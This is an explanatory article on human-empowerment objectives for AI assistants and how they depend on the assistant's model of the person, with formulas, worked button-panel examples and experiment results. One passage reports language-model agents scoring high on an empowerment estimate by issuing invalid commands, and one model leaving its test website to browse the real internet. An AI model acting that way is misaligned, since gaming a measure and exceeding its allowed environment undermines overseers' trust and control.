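# How human-empowerment objectives depend on the assistant's model of the human

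## What human empowerment measures and where a model of the person enters

Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens afterwards. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have proposed it as an objective for AI assistants. The assistant would act so that the person can bring about more things and would leave the choice among them to the person, instead of working out what the person wants and pursuing it for them. The assistant might be a robot that clears obstacles from a corridor, or a language model that helps someone write code. In both cases, it has to compute the person's empowerment, which it can do only from assumptions about what the person is able to do and how they behave. These assumptions are its human model, whether a designer wrote them or the assistant learned them from data. Proponents and critics disagree about how much the objective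 depends on that model.

### Why raise a person's power instead of inferring their goals

In much of the work on AI assistance, the assistant infers a reward function (a numerical description of what a person wants) from the person's behaviour, then helps them achieve those goals. But behaviour is weak evidence about goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) points out that people act suboptimally, sometimes do not know their own goals, and change their preferences, and that an assistant optimising a slightly wrong reward function can do serious harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds that the standard goal-inference framework assumes a true utility function that the assistant can identify, and cites work arguing that human goals shift and cannot be reliably identified.

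*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the alternative with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals wrongly concludes that the person wants B and opens that door instead. A robot that tries to widen what the person can reach opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not widen the person's reach, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C. This second robot doesn't need to infer the person's goal, but it does need to know their size.

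The same researchers tested the idea in a grid world. A simulated person walked greedily towards a goal, heavy blocks stood in the way, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. In one version, the person began in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. When the assistant considered only two candidate goals and one of them was correct, goal inference succeeded in every trial and the person took 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The empowerment method succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal, because the simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence. Much of the gap was due to the layout, since goal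 inference still succeeded at least 90% of the time when the person began in a corner. The experiment shows that goal inference is faster when the list of candidates is short and includes the true goal, but that empowerment is more reliable when the list is long or omits it.

A second motive is to keep the person the main actor in pursuing their goal. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can help the person through by clearing a path or by carrying them, but only clearing the path lets them get through by their own effort. Du and colleagues count this in favour of their approach. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, with a coding assistant that fills in predictable text and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

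Jacob Cannell makes a more ambitious case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, starting from instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly all final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as wealth, health and knowledge. If that is right, Cannell argues, a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". This requires much more of empowerment than clearing hallways does, because people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family can then travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct their decision for that reason.

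### Mutual information and channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *Empowerment* with animals and robots in mind, not assistants. They wanted a single quantity that would explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and they proposed that all three gain control over what happens to them. Counting the available actions would measure control poorly, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they used Claude Shannon's theory of communication, treating the agent's action as a signal sent through a "control channel" and the agent's later situation as the signal that comes out.

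Suppose a person stands at a panel with four buttons. Each button reliably opens a different door into a different room, and the person walks through whichever door opens. An observer who sees only the room can work out which button the person pressed. Mutual information measures how much the observer learns on average:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is how often the person presses button a, p(s | a) is the chance of reaching room s after that press, and p(s) is how often the person reaches room s overall. The sum runs over every pair of button and room. If the person presses all four buttons equally often, each room has an overall probability of 1/4, which rises to 1 when the person presses the button for that room. The ratio p(s | a)/p(s) is then 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and the mutual information is 2 bits, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no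 questions. If the buttons instead opened doors at random, the ratio would be 1 and the mutual information would be zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the person presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of pressing could produce. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as this capacity, with a sequence of n actions going in and the agent's sensor reading n steps later coming out:

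Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

With four reliable buttons and four rooms, empowerment is again 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, there are only three outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Someone who pressed all four buttons equally often would transmit only 1.5 bits, because half of the presses would lead to the shared room. The capacity is calculated for the best pattern of presses, in which the person reaches each room a third of the time.

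Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that this maximising behaviour is used to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do in it. An agent can raise its empowerment by standing where it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps.

Klyubin and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent can perceive. If you can make a certain neuron fire but never notice any result, that control adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see it. Many later authors measure the state of the world instead. One reason to do so, according to Cannell, is that a mirror raises a person's perceptual score by making their movements highly visible to them, but gives them almost no power over anything.

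### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues drop the maximisation. Their objective, effective empowerment, is the information that the person's actions do carry about the future, given how the person and the assistant in fact behave:

Effective empowerment = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

At each time t, the formula takes the mutual information between the person's action aₜ and a future state s⁺, given the present state sₜ. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, and the discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, sets how far ahead it is on average. When γ is 0.9, the average is about ten steps. The same factor reduces the weight of later moments in the sum, and E is the average over the ways events could unfold. Because the formula adds up many moments, an assistant can score well by acting now to give the person more influence later. Myers and colleagues chose this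 version partly because it is easier to estimate, since an assistant can collect examples of what a person does but not of what the person would do if they used their options to the full.

The two measures can differ widely at the panel. A person who presses only the first button has an empowerment of 2 bits, because the other three doors remain available. Their effective empowerment is zero, because the press never varies, so the room carries no information about it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. Maximising the capacity, which the paper calls potential empowerment, takes the hiker to a mountain peak where many trails begin and keeps them there, while maximising effective empowerment sends them down different trails. The terminology is not settled, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses "empowerment"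 alone for the effective kind.

Neither score measures whether people get what they want. The person who always presses the first button may love the room behind it. If someone rewired the panel so that every button opened a door other than the one on its label, each button would still lead to its own room. Both scores would stay the same, but a person who trusted the labels would always end up in the wrong room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which is one reason some researchers prefer goal-attainment power, a score based on the chance that a person would reach each of many possible goals.

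Ji and colleagues show that a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to whatever task comes next if the world has a finite number of states and the possible goals are spread evenly in every direction. The guarantee disappears when the goals are lopsided, as real goals surely are. In worlds with continuous states, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless for later tasks. A panel that could turn a lamp to any of 1,024 shades would give 10 bits of empowerment, five times as many as the four doors, but it wouldn't help someone who needed to leave the building.

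### Salge and Polani's rule for robots

Several researchers had discussed empowerment as a motive for a machine acting on its own behalf. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also keep a human's empowerment high. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws are, in order of priority: a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself. Salge and Polani objected that these laws depend on words such as "harm", whose meaning lawyers dispute and robots understand even less well. They suggested three channel capacities instead. The human's empowerment stands in for safety, and the robot's empowerment for self-preservation. The capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which they call transfer empowerment, stands in for something like obedience, since it is high when the robot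 responds predictably to the human.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being hurt. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It drops when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. Blocking the beam raises the person's empowerment only when they are close enough to cross it, so the robot would help when the person can make use of it, although nobody has told it what a laser is or where the person is going.

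Salge and Polani do not present this as a complete ethics for robots. The calculation covers a fixed number of steps ahead, and with a short horizon it suits immediate dangers such as a fall into a pit. It works poorly when people accept a restriction now to gain more freedom later, as with environmental law. The robot also has to distinguish the human from the surroundings and know which actions the human could take, how they perceive the world and what their body can do. Salge and Polani call this "not a trivial problem", but they think it is manageable because a rough model of human bodies and senses would carry over between situations.

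### The four parts of a human model

That list covers the person's body and senses. A fuller account of what an assistant might assume about a person has four parts: which actions are available to them, how reliably they can perceive and carry out those actions, how they choose among them, and how they react to the assistant. The button panel shows how each part affects the score. The figures below are in bits for a single press, and they assume the person uses the available buttons equally often, except where the person's habits are at issue.

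| The person at the panel | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Can use all four buttons without mistakes | 2 | 2 |
| Cannot reach one of the buttons | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Hits a wrong button one time in ten | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Presses only the first button | 2 | 0 |
| Always presses the button that the assistant lights up | 2 | 0 |

For a panel, the list of available actions is nearly a plain fact about the world, but in other settings it can depend on assumptions about the person. In Du and colleagues' grid world, the assistant assumed that the person could step into any adjacent free space, which was true of the simulated person but would be false of many real ones. The problem is worse on a computer. Cannell observes that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters. A naive capacity calculation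 counts that money as practically theirs because typing the string is physically possible, even though no person could work out which string to type.

The figure for slips, 1.37 bits, assumes that a slip is equally likely to land on any of the other three buttons. It also treats the control channel as running from the button the person meant to press to the room they end up in. An assistant that records only physical presses would report 2 bits, because each press still opens its own door. To detect the loss, it needs a model of the person's intentions, or at least of their error rate. Limits on perception have a similar effect. If two of the buttons look alike and the person can only guess between them, they have three distinguishable choices, and the score is again 1.58 bits.

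The capacity does not depend on how the person chooses, because it is always calculated for the most informative pattern of pressing. Heitzig and Potham object that this takes no account of bounded rationality, the limits on how well real people reason and decide. Effective empowerment does depend on the person's choices, and is 1.75 bits for someone who presses the first button half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth of the time each.

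Assumptions about how a person chooses can also change what a machine does. Salge and Polani describe a computer game, built by Guckelsberger and colleagues, in which a companion character acted to maintain both its own empowerment and the player's. The companion's model treated all of the player's moves as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it avoided standing where the player could shoot it. When the researchers changed the model to assume that the player would not kill the companion, without changing the game's rules, the companion became less inclined to flee. This is only indirect evidence about human empowerment, because the change affected the companion's behavior through its own empowerment.

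Reactions to the assistant are the hardest part to specify, because the assistant's own behaviour helps produce them. Suppose the assistant recommends one of four buttons each time by lighting it up. If the person always obeys, the light determines which button they press, so their effective empowerment is zero. If they follow the light four times in five and otherwise pick evenly among the other three buttons, their effective empowerment is about 1.04 bits. Both figures treat the light as part of the present state. If the calculation leaves the light out and the assistant varies its recommendations evenly, the fully obedient person scores 2 bits, as if the choices had been their own.

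The capacity also depends on how reliably the assistant responds. If it fetches the person something new whenever they wave, the wave acts as a fifth button, and the capacity rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani welcome this kind of gain because people can learn such signals and use them to direct a robot. But the capacity rises as soon as the assistant responds consistently, whether or not the person ever finds out that waving works.

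Researchers disagree about how much of this an assistant has to model. Myers and colleagues hold that it needs no explicit human model, because whatever matters about a person's ability and habits will show up in data on their actions and what follows from them. Heitzig and Potham want the model written into the objective as a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for how a fallible person would act if they had a given goal. Power then means what such a person could achieve, not what a perfect reasoner could. Sceptics of the whole approach reply that an assistant that stops guessing what people want still has to work out what they are capable of. They argue that deciding which human mistakes and limits to count is an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of inferring goals.

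## The case that observed actions are enough

To infer a person's goals from their actions, an assistant needs a theory of how that person turns goals into actions. Someone who walks past the kitchen may not be hungry, or may have forgotten they were going to lunch. If the theory is wrong, the assistant infers the wrong goal and helps with the wrong thing.

An assistant can observe a person's influence more easily than their intentions. If it has recorded a thousand presses at the four-button panel, it knows which room followed each press. It can then calculate how much the person's choices affected where they went without knowing why they made them. Since 2020, researchers have tried to use this by counting the places a person could reach, by learning from records of what a person does, and by using a language model to predict what a programmer will type next. These methods avoid inferring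 goals, but each still relies on assumptions about the person.

### Counting what the person can reach

In the gridworld that Du and colleagues built, the goal-inference assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every step the person took. To do this, it needed a model of how someone with a given goal would walk. The empowerment assistant didn't need such a model, and it was more reliable when the list of goals was long or left out the person's actual goal.

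To score a situation, the empowerment assistant sampled 1,000 possible trajectories, counted the distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks, and took the logarithm of the count. Sixteen arrangements would score 4 bits. If every move has exactly one result, the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes is the channel capacity.

The count depends on which moves the assistant thinks the person can make. Du and colleagues assumed that the person could enter any adjacent free square. This would overestimate the options of someone in a wheelchair if some of those squares were up a step. Counting also ignores mistakes. A person at the panel who presses a wrong button one time in ten can still end up in any of the four rooms, so a count would give 2 bits, but their capacity is only 1.37 bits.

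Ignoring the goal also slows people down. People trapped in the centre needed 1.91 steps on average with an assistant that knew the goal, compared with 4.8 under empowerment. The average rose to 6.71 with a quicker approximation of the empowerment score, which Du and colleagues also used in a study of people landing a simulated spacecraft. They suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. When goal inference got stuck because a block covered the true goal, the assistant would switch to empowerment and move the block, which was restricting the person's movements.

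A later experiment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that assumptions about people can enter the calculation in less obvious ways. In 400 small generated grids, an assistant helped one person, the user, while a bystander pursued their own goals. The trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 49–96% of the grids under goal inference and in 27–56% under empowerment, depending on what the assistant could do. The gap was widest, at 96% against 27%, when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three time steps.

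The paper attributes the empowerment assistant's restraint to the way it calculated the user's options. The assistant simulated futures in which the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for their movements and had less to gain by stopping them. But the experimenters had programmed the bystander to plan a path to each goal. The assistant's false assumption about the bystander made it behave better in this case, but other false assumptions about people might not.

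### Learning from what the person does

Sampling a person's possible moves is practical in a small grid but not in a kitchen, where the assistant sees only images and the possibilities multiply with every step. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore replaces the sampling with records of what the person did and what followed. Myers and colleagues describe this as assistance "without assuming a human model". They say they need only one structural assumption, that the environment contains something that counts as the human's actions.

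Effective empowerment compares the probability of a future state given what the person just did with the probability of the same state when their action is unknown. Both probabilities are hard to estimate directly from images, so the method trains neural networks on the easier task of telling real futures from wrong ones. The networks produce three lists of numbers, called φ, φ′ and ψ. φ describes the present state together with the person's action and the assistant's action, φ′ leaves out the person's action, and ψ describes a future state.

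During training, the method takes a batch of recorded moments and pairs each one with a state that did follow it. It adjusts the networks so that the lists for a true pair match closely and the lists for a mismatched pair do not. Researchers call this contrastive learning. The measure of a match is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After enough training, the match between φ and ψ approximates the logarithm of how much more likely that future is after this state and these actions than it is in the records as a whole. The match between φ′ and ψ approximates the same quantity without the person's action. Subtracting one from the other removes the overall frequency:

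φ·ψ − φ′·ψ ≈ log [ P(future | state, both actions) / P(future | state, assistant's action) ] + constant

The average of the logarithm on the right is the mutual information between the person's action and the future. The constant doesn't matter, because it is the same whatever the assistant does. The assistant receives the difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to bring about situations where the reward is high. It then collects new records and repeats the cycle.

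Suppose the panel is in a large building, and a certain room accounts for one in 40 recorded futures. If the assistant knows that the person has pressed the button for that room, the room's probability is 1, which is 40 times its overall frequency, so the first match is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. If the assistant knows only that the person is at the panel and uses all four buttons equally, the probability is 1/4, ten times the overall frequency, and the second match is 3.32 bits. The difference is 2 bits, as in the direct calculation. If the person always presses that button, both matches are 5.32 bits and the assistant gets no reward.

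In a harder version of the gridworld, with five to ten blocks, this method did much better than Du and colleagues' approximation, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' approximation | Random actions |
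|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment came first in every kitchen, beating the next-best method by 19% to 40%. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the human player had put an onion in a pot and then add its own to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and finishing that one might have been more efficient. This gave the player's choice of pot more effect on what the two of them cooked.

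The comparison is less informative about goal inference, because the reward-inference assistant did no better than random actions in two kitchens and barely better in the third. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger goal-inference assistant to help people build houses in an environment based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts which block belongs at each position and revises its predictions as the player builds. In simulation, it cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179, and real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. This weakens one of the original motives for empowerment, because it suggests that goal inference can work even with a huge number of possible goals if they have a common structure that the assistant can learn.

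The same work supports the other half of the case, that goal inference needs a good human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Those that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast. Those that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning and were based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Myers and colleagues' method does not require choosing among such models.

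This approach still requires the assistant to see the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice, and to share the person's view of the state. The assistant also learns by trial and error alongside the person, so a real person would have to put up with its early mistakes. No real person did so in the experiments. The partner in Overcooked was a program that imitated recorded players, so the assistant learned from the behaviour of a human model, even though the objective doesn't include one.

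With real people, the method would still learn a model of the person, though not one that anyone could read. The probability of the future state, several steps ahead, depends on everything the person does in between, so the networks have to capture the person's habits as well as the kitchen's layout and the assistant's behaviour. The advantage is that no designer has to decide how rational people are. But the records cover only what the person has done, and don't show what they could do with a button they have never tried. The records also don't separate slips from choices, so a slip can add to the score just as an intended press would. Heitzig and Potham see an explicit model as an advantage for this kind of reason, since a designer can state openly what the person knows and expects.

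### From influence to reward

Influence is valuable only if it helps people get what they want, and Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. It assumes that the person chooses by a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0. With β at zero the person picks the better one half the time, with β at 2 they pick it 88% of the time, and with β at 10 almost always. The theorem then states:

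√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718, the average reward lies between 0 and 1, and information is in natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each. If β is 10 and effective empowerment is 4 units, the average reward must be at least 0.54. An assistant that raises effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on people's average reward.

The floor depends on three more assumptions. First, people's possible reward functions are spread uniformly over the states of the world. The floor applies to the average across these people, so it guarantees nothing for any particular person. Second, every state must be reachable. Third, the horizon must be very long, with the discount factor close to 1.

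The long horizon matters in the proof because, when every state stays within reach, one action has almost no lasting effect on where a person ends up. Far enough ahead, an observer can use the action to predict the future only by inferring what the person wants, since that shapes where they will spend their time. So actions cannot carry more information about the distant future than they carry about the person's reward function. That information is limited by how much the person's choices differ from uniformly random choice. A softmax chooser's choices differ from it only when some options are worth more to them than others, which is how reward enters the inequality.

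The result fails over short horizons. Someone who presses the four buttons at random has a β of zero. The inequality would allow a person with β near zero almost no effective empowerment, but over a single press the random presser scores the full 2 bits. Myers and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their experiments. The algorithm runs without the softmax rule, but the argument that its score tracks what people want relies on an explicit model of how they choose.

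Researchers have tested whether the link holds outside the theorem on AI agents, but not on people. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) adapted the contrastive method to text and estimated how much language models influenced websites and software tools. In small games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On realistic websites, models with more effective empowerment earned more reward in three of the four types of task, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This is good evidence that a program can estimate influence from a record of behaviour, without a list of goals.

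The exceptions are more relevant to human models. In one set of customer-service tasks, the weakest models had the highest scores. They kept inventing tool commands, and each invalid command produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next. In another case, a model left the test website in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that the measure becomes less informative when all the models are close to failing. A person new to a computer system could look influential for the same reason, if everything they type produces a different error message. To distinguish that from control, the assistant would have to know what the person was trying to do, or at least whether they expected the result.

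### Finishing the predictable parts of a program

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, describes how to train a coding assistant on finished programs, without trial and error with a live partner. Programmers often accept a long block of code from an assistant, then have to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong guess about what they wanted. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to stop before it makes that guess.

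The argument starts from effective empowerment. When a programmer types routine code, anyone could predict the next few words, so typing them carries little information about how the program will turn out. More exactly, the mutual information between the next token (a word or part of one) and the later text cannot exceed that token's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. If the assistant fills in the predictable tokens, the programmer reaches the next real decision sooner.

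To create training examples, the method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then reads the text that in fact comes next and calculates how likely that text was, one token at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

and then to stop. The threshold η sets how predictable the whole suggestion must be, since the condition means that its likelihood must exceed 2^−η. In simulations Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which requires a likelihood of about 80%. In their study with people they set it to 4, which requires only about 6%. For a suggestion of ten tokens, that is an average likelihood of 98% per token in the first case and 76% in the second.

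With the first setting, the assistant adds only text to which the language model assigns a probability near one. With the second, it may add a line whose exact wording has only a one-in-sixteen probability under the model. A programmer might still be happy with that line, because many different lines can do the same job, but it is harder to say that the assistant "completes the obvious and no more". Ellis and colleagues chose the higher threshold because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so people's preferences helped decide when the assistant should stop, even though training used no human feedback.

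The language model that calculates the likelihoods serves as the human model, because it estimates what a programmer would write next. Ellis and colleagues used the assistant's own base model, before any further training, and gave it the code so far but not the problem the code was meant to solve. The model does not account for who is typing, so a line gets the same likelihood whether the programmer is an expert who would write it without thinking or a beginner who could not write it at all. The likelihood measures how predictable a choice is but does not measure how much the choice affects the program. The assistant may therefore stop and leave a variable name to the programmer, because the name can be hard to guess even when it makes no difference to what the program does.

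The first tests used a language model, Gemma-3-27B, as a simulated user. It worked on 554 programming problems, accepting or rejecting each of the assistant's suggestions and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama-3.3-70B as the user. For each of three assistants, the table compares the share of problems solved using the version trained with the stopping rule with the share solved using the best alternative, either an untrained assistant or one trained to make suggestions of a fixed length.

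| Assistant | Gemma as user, stopping rule | Gemma as user, best alternative | Llama as user, stopping rule | Llama as user, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The stopping rule did best in every comparison, although its two-point lead for Qwen3-8B with Llama as the user is within the margin of error. But the assistants had trained on solutions written by the same model that played the user. When Gemma was the user, they had trained on 4,138 of Gemma's attempts at other problems, and the same was true of Llama. They had therefore learned to predict the writer they would later help, which an assistant can't do for a user whose writing it hasn't seen.

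This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The assistants that made fixed-length suggestions were trained on the same solutions and did about as well as untrained assistants or worse, so familiarity with the user's writing was not enough. The simulated user was still a poor stand-in for a person. Gemma accepted 63% to 67% of the suggestions from assistants with the stopping rule, while people in the later study accepted about 8%. Part of the gap comes from the different thresholds and from Gemma's instructions, which were to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs. People have other reasons to ignore a suggestion, such as being halfway through a thought.

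Eighteen people took part in that study. Each worked on one of two short Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B with the stopping rule. The other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the assistant with the stopping rule more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91.

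Some of these differences reflect how much the assistants suggested. The assistant with the stopping rule made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, and the other made about 333, averaging 82. So people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant they preferred, roughly 17 against 21. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people also deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from it, about 22% against 16%. The preference is evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but the study didn't report whether participants got further with their programs or measure their empowerment. Since the other assistant had no extra training, the study also can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training.

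The Minecraft experiments suggest a limit to how much this kind of help can achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant that, like code-completion tools, acted only when it was confident about the player's next move. The simulated player needed 240 actions with it and 245 alone, compared with 179 with an assistant that inferred the player's goal. The first assistant did not use Ellis and colleagues' rule, and results from a building game may not carry over to code editing. But when most of a task depends on what the person wants, an assistant that completes only the predictable parts leaves most of it to them.

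### Cannell's argument about long-term plans

These experiments all involve short tasks. Jacob Cannell's argument from instrumental convergence concerns AI far more capable than people, and it gets stronger the further ahead the AI plans. People's values change over time, so the AI's errors in modeling them grow the further ahead it plans, while the usefulness of power changes much less. Cannell therefore argues that, over a long enough period, an AI that tries to increase a person's power will act much like one that knew their values all along.

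Cannell also argues that the necessary tools will exist anyway, because any highly capable AI will need to predict what people do and judge which situations leave it able to act. A designer could apply the same judgement to people. If a technical obstacle made it impossible to measure human power, it would probably also stop an AI from measuring its own power, and so from seeking it.

As early evidence, Cannell cites a gridworld experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant tried to increase another agent's choices without knowing what that agent wanted. The assistant learned to open a door for the agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the agent enter a narrow tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go. This fits Cannell's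 claim that long horizons bring empowerment closer to what people want, although a gridworld is much simpler than a human life.

Cannell accepts that the match is incomplete. People spend power as well as save it, and an AI that maximised only their long-term options would have them save their money instead of buying an expensive dinner. Cannell proposes using learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for the long term, though critics reply that the values this leaves out are among those that matter most. Even if Cannell is right, the argument only removes the need to build a detailed model of people's values into the objective. The AI would still have to recognise someone as the same person as they change, and estimate what they can work out.

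## The case for building a fallible person into the objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds an estimate of a person's abilities into the assistant's objective. The assistant uses an explicit model of the person, including their habits, mistakes and beliefs about other people, to calculate how likely they would be to reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it. It then combines these probabilities into a score, measured in bits, for the person's goal-attainment power.

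The four-button panel shows what the human model adds. Suppose two people always press the first button. One loves the room behind it but would press a different button if they wanted to go somewhere else. The other presses it out of compulsion, wherever they want to go. Both have an empowerment of 2 bits and an effective empowerment of zero, but goal-attainment power is 2 bits for the first person and zero for the second. Their presses would be identical, so the assistant can tell them apart only if its human model already contains the difference.

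### From possible goals to a score

The calculation starts with a list of possible goals, each a set of states of the world that someone might want, such as being in the third room. The assistant has no belief about which of these goals the person holds. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that nobody has to collect data on a particular person's aims.

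For each goal, the assistant predicts how the person would act if they had it. This prediction is the goal-conditioned policy, and it mixes two ways of choosing:

P(action | goal) = ν × habit(action) + (1 − ν) × softmax(action)

With probability ν, the person follows a habit or social norm. Otherwise they choose an action by the softmax rule with rationality parameter β, based on how likely each action seems to lead to the goal. Because β can vary with the situation, the assistant has a reason to create situations in which people make fewer mistakes.

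How promising an action seems to a person also depends on what they expect others to do. The model gives each person fixed beliefs about this, which may be wrong. Where the norm is to drive on the right, most people expect others to keep right and so keep right themselves. An assistant with this model would also keep right, without being given a traffic rule, because collisions reduce people's power.

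Finally, the assistant calculates the probability P(g) that a person who behaves this way would reach goal g, given what it plans to do itself and what it predicts others will do. The score is

Goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ P(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than one, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural choice. The table applies the formula to the panel with ζ = 2, counting each room as one goal and ignoring delays.

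| The person at the panel | Chance of reaching the room they want | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 2 bits |
| β = 4 | 95% | 1.85 bits |
| β = 4, but presses the first button from habit one time in five | 96% for the first room, 76% for the others | 1.40 bits |
| β = 2 | 71% | 1.02 bits |
| Faces buttons that open doors at random | 25% | −2 bits |

An exponent ζ above 1 lowers the score for outcomes a person can't reach reliably. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of rooms. They can then reach any one of the four rooms with probability one half. If ζ were 1, this would score 1 bit, the same as a free choice between two rooms. With ζ at 2 it scores zero, so the assistant has a reason to replace the coin tosses with something dependable.

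The assistant combines the scores of several people, giving the most weight to those with the least power. With the recommended settings, no gain to someone who already had at least 1 bit can make up for another person's fall from 1 bit to zero.

### A model chosen for its incentives

Parts of this human model are deliberately unrealistic. When the modelled person compares actions, they expect the assistant to respond with the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is "not for realism". They chose it because it rewards the assistant for ruling actions out, for instance by labelling its buttons and binding itself to the labels. The assumption also simplifies the calculation. Because the modelled person reacts to the assistant's commitments and ignores its private plans, the assistant can work out the person's behaviour before its own policy.

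Building a pessimistic human model into the objective can reasonably be defended, because the purpose of an objective is to produce good behaviour. A designer who wants a predictable assistant can use such a model to get one, without the assistant having to guess anyone's goals. The pessimism also affects only the person's choices. The assistant uses its real policy to calculate whether those choices would succeed.

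The drawback is that the score no longer estimates anyone's actual power. Suppose the assistant operates the doors at the panel and has opened the right one every day for a year, but has never promised to. A real visitor would press the buttons with confidence and have 2 bits of power. The modelled visitor expects that any door might stay shut, so they see no difference between the buttons and press at random, which scores −2 bits. An assistant that relied on this score would give up four dependable doors for two guaranteed ones, which score about 1 bit. The designer could fix this by adding the visitor's trust to the model as a habit, but that habit would have to be realistic.

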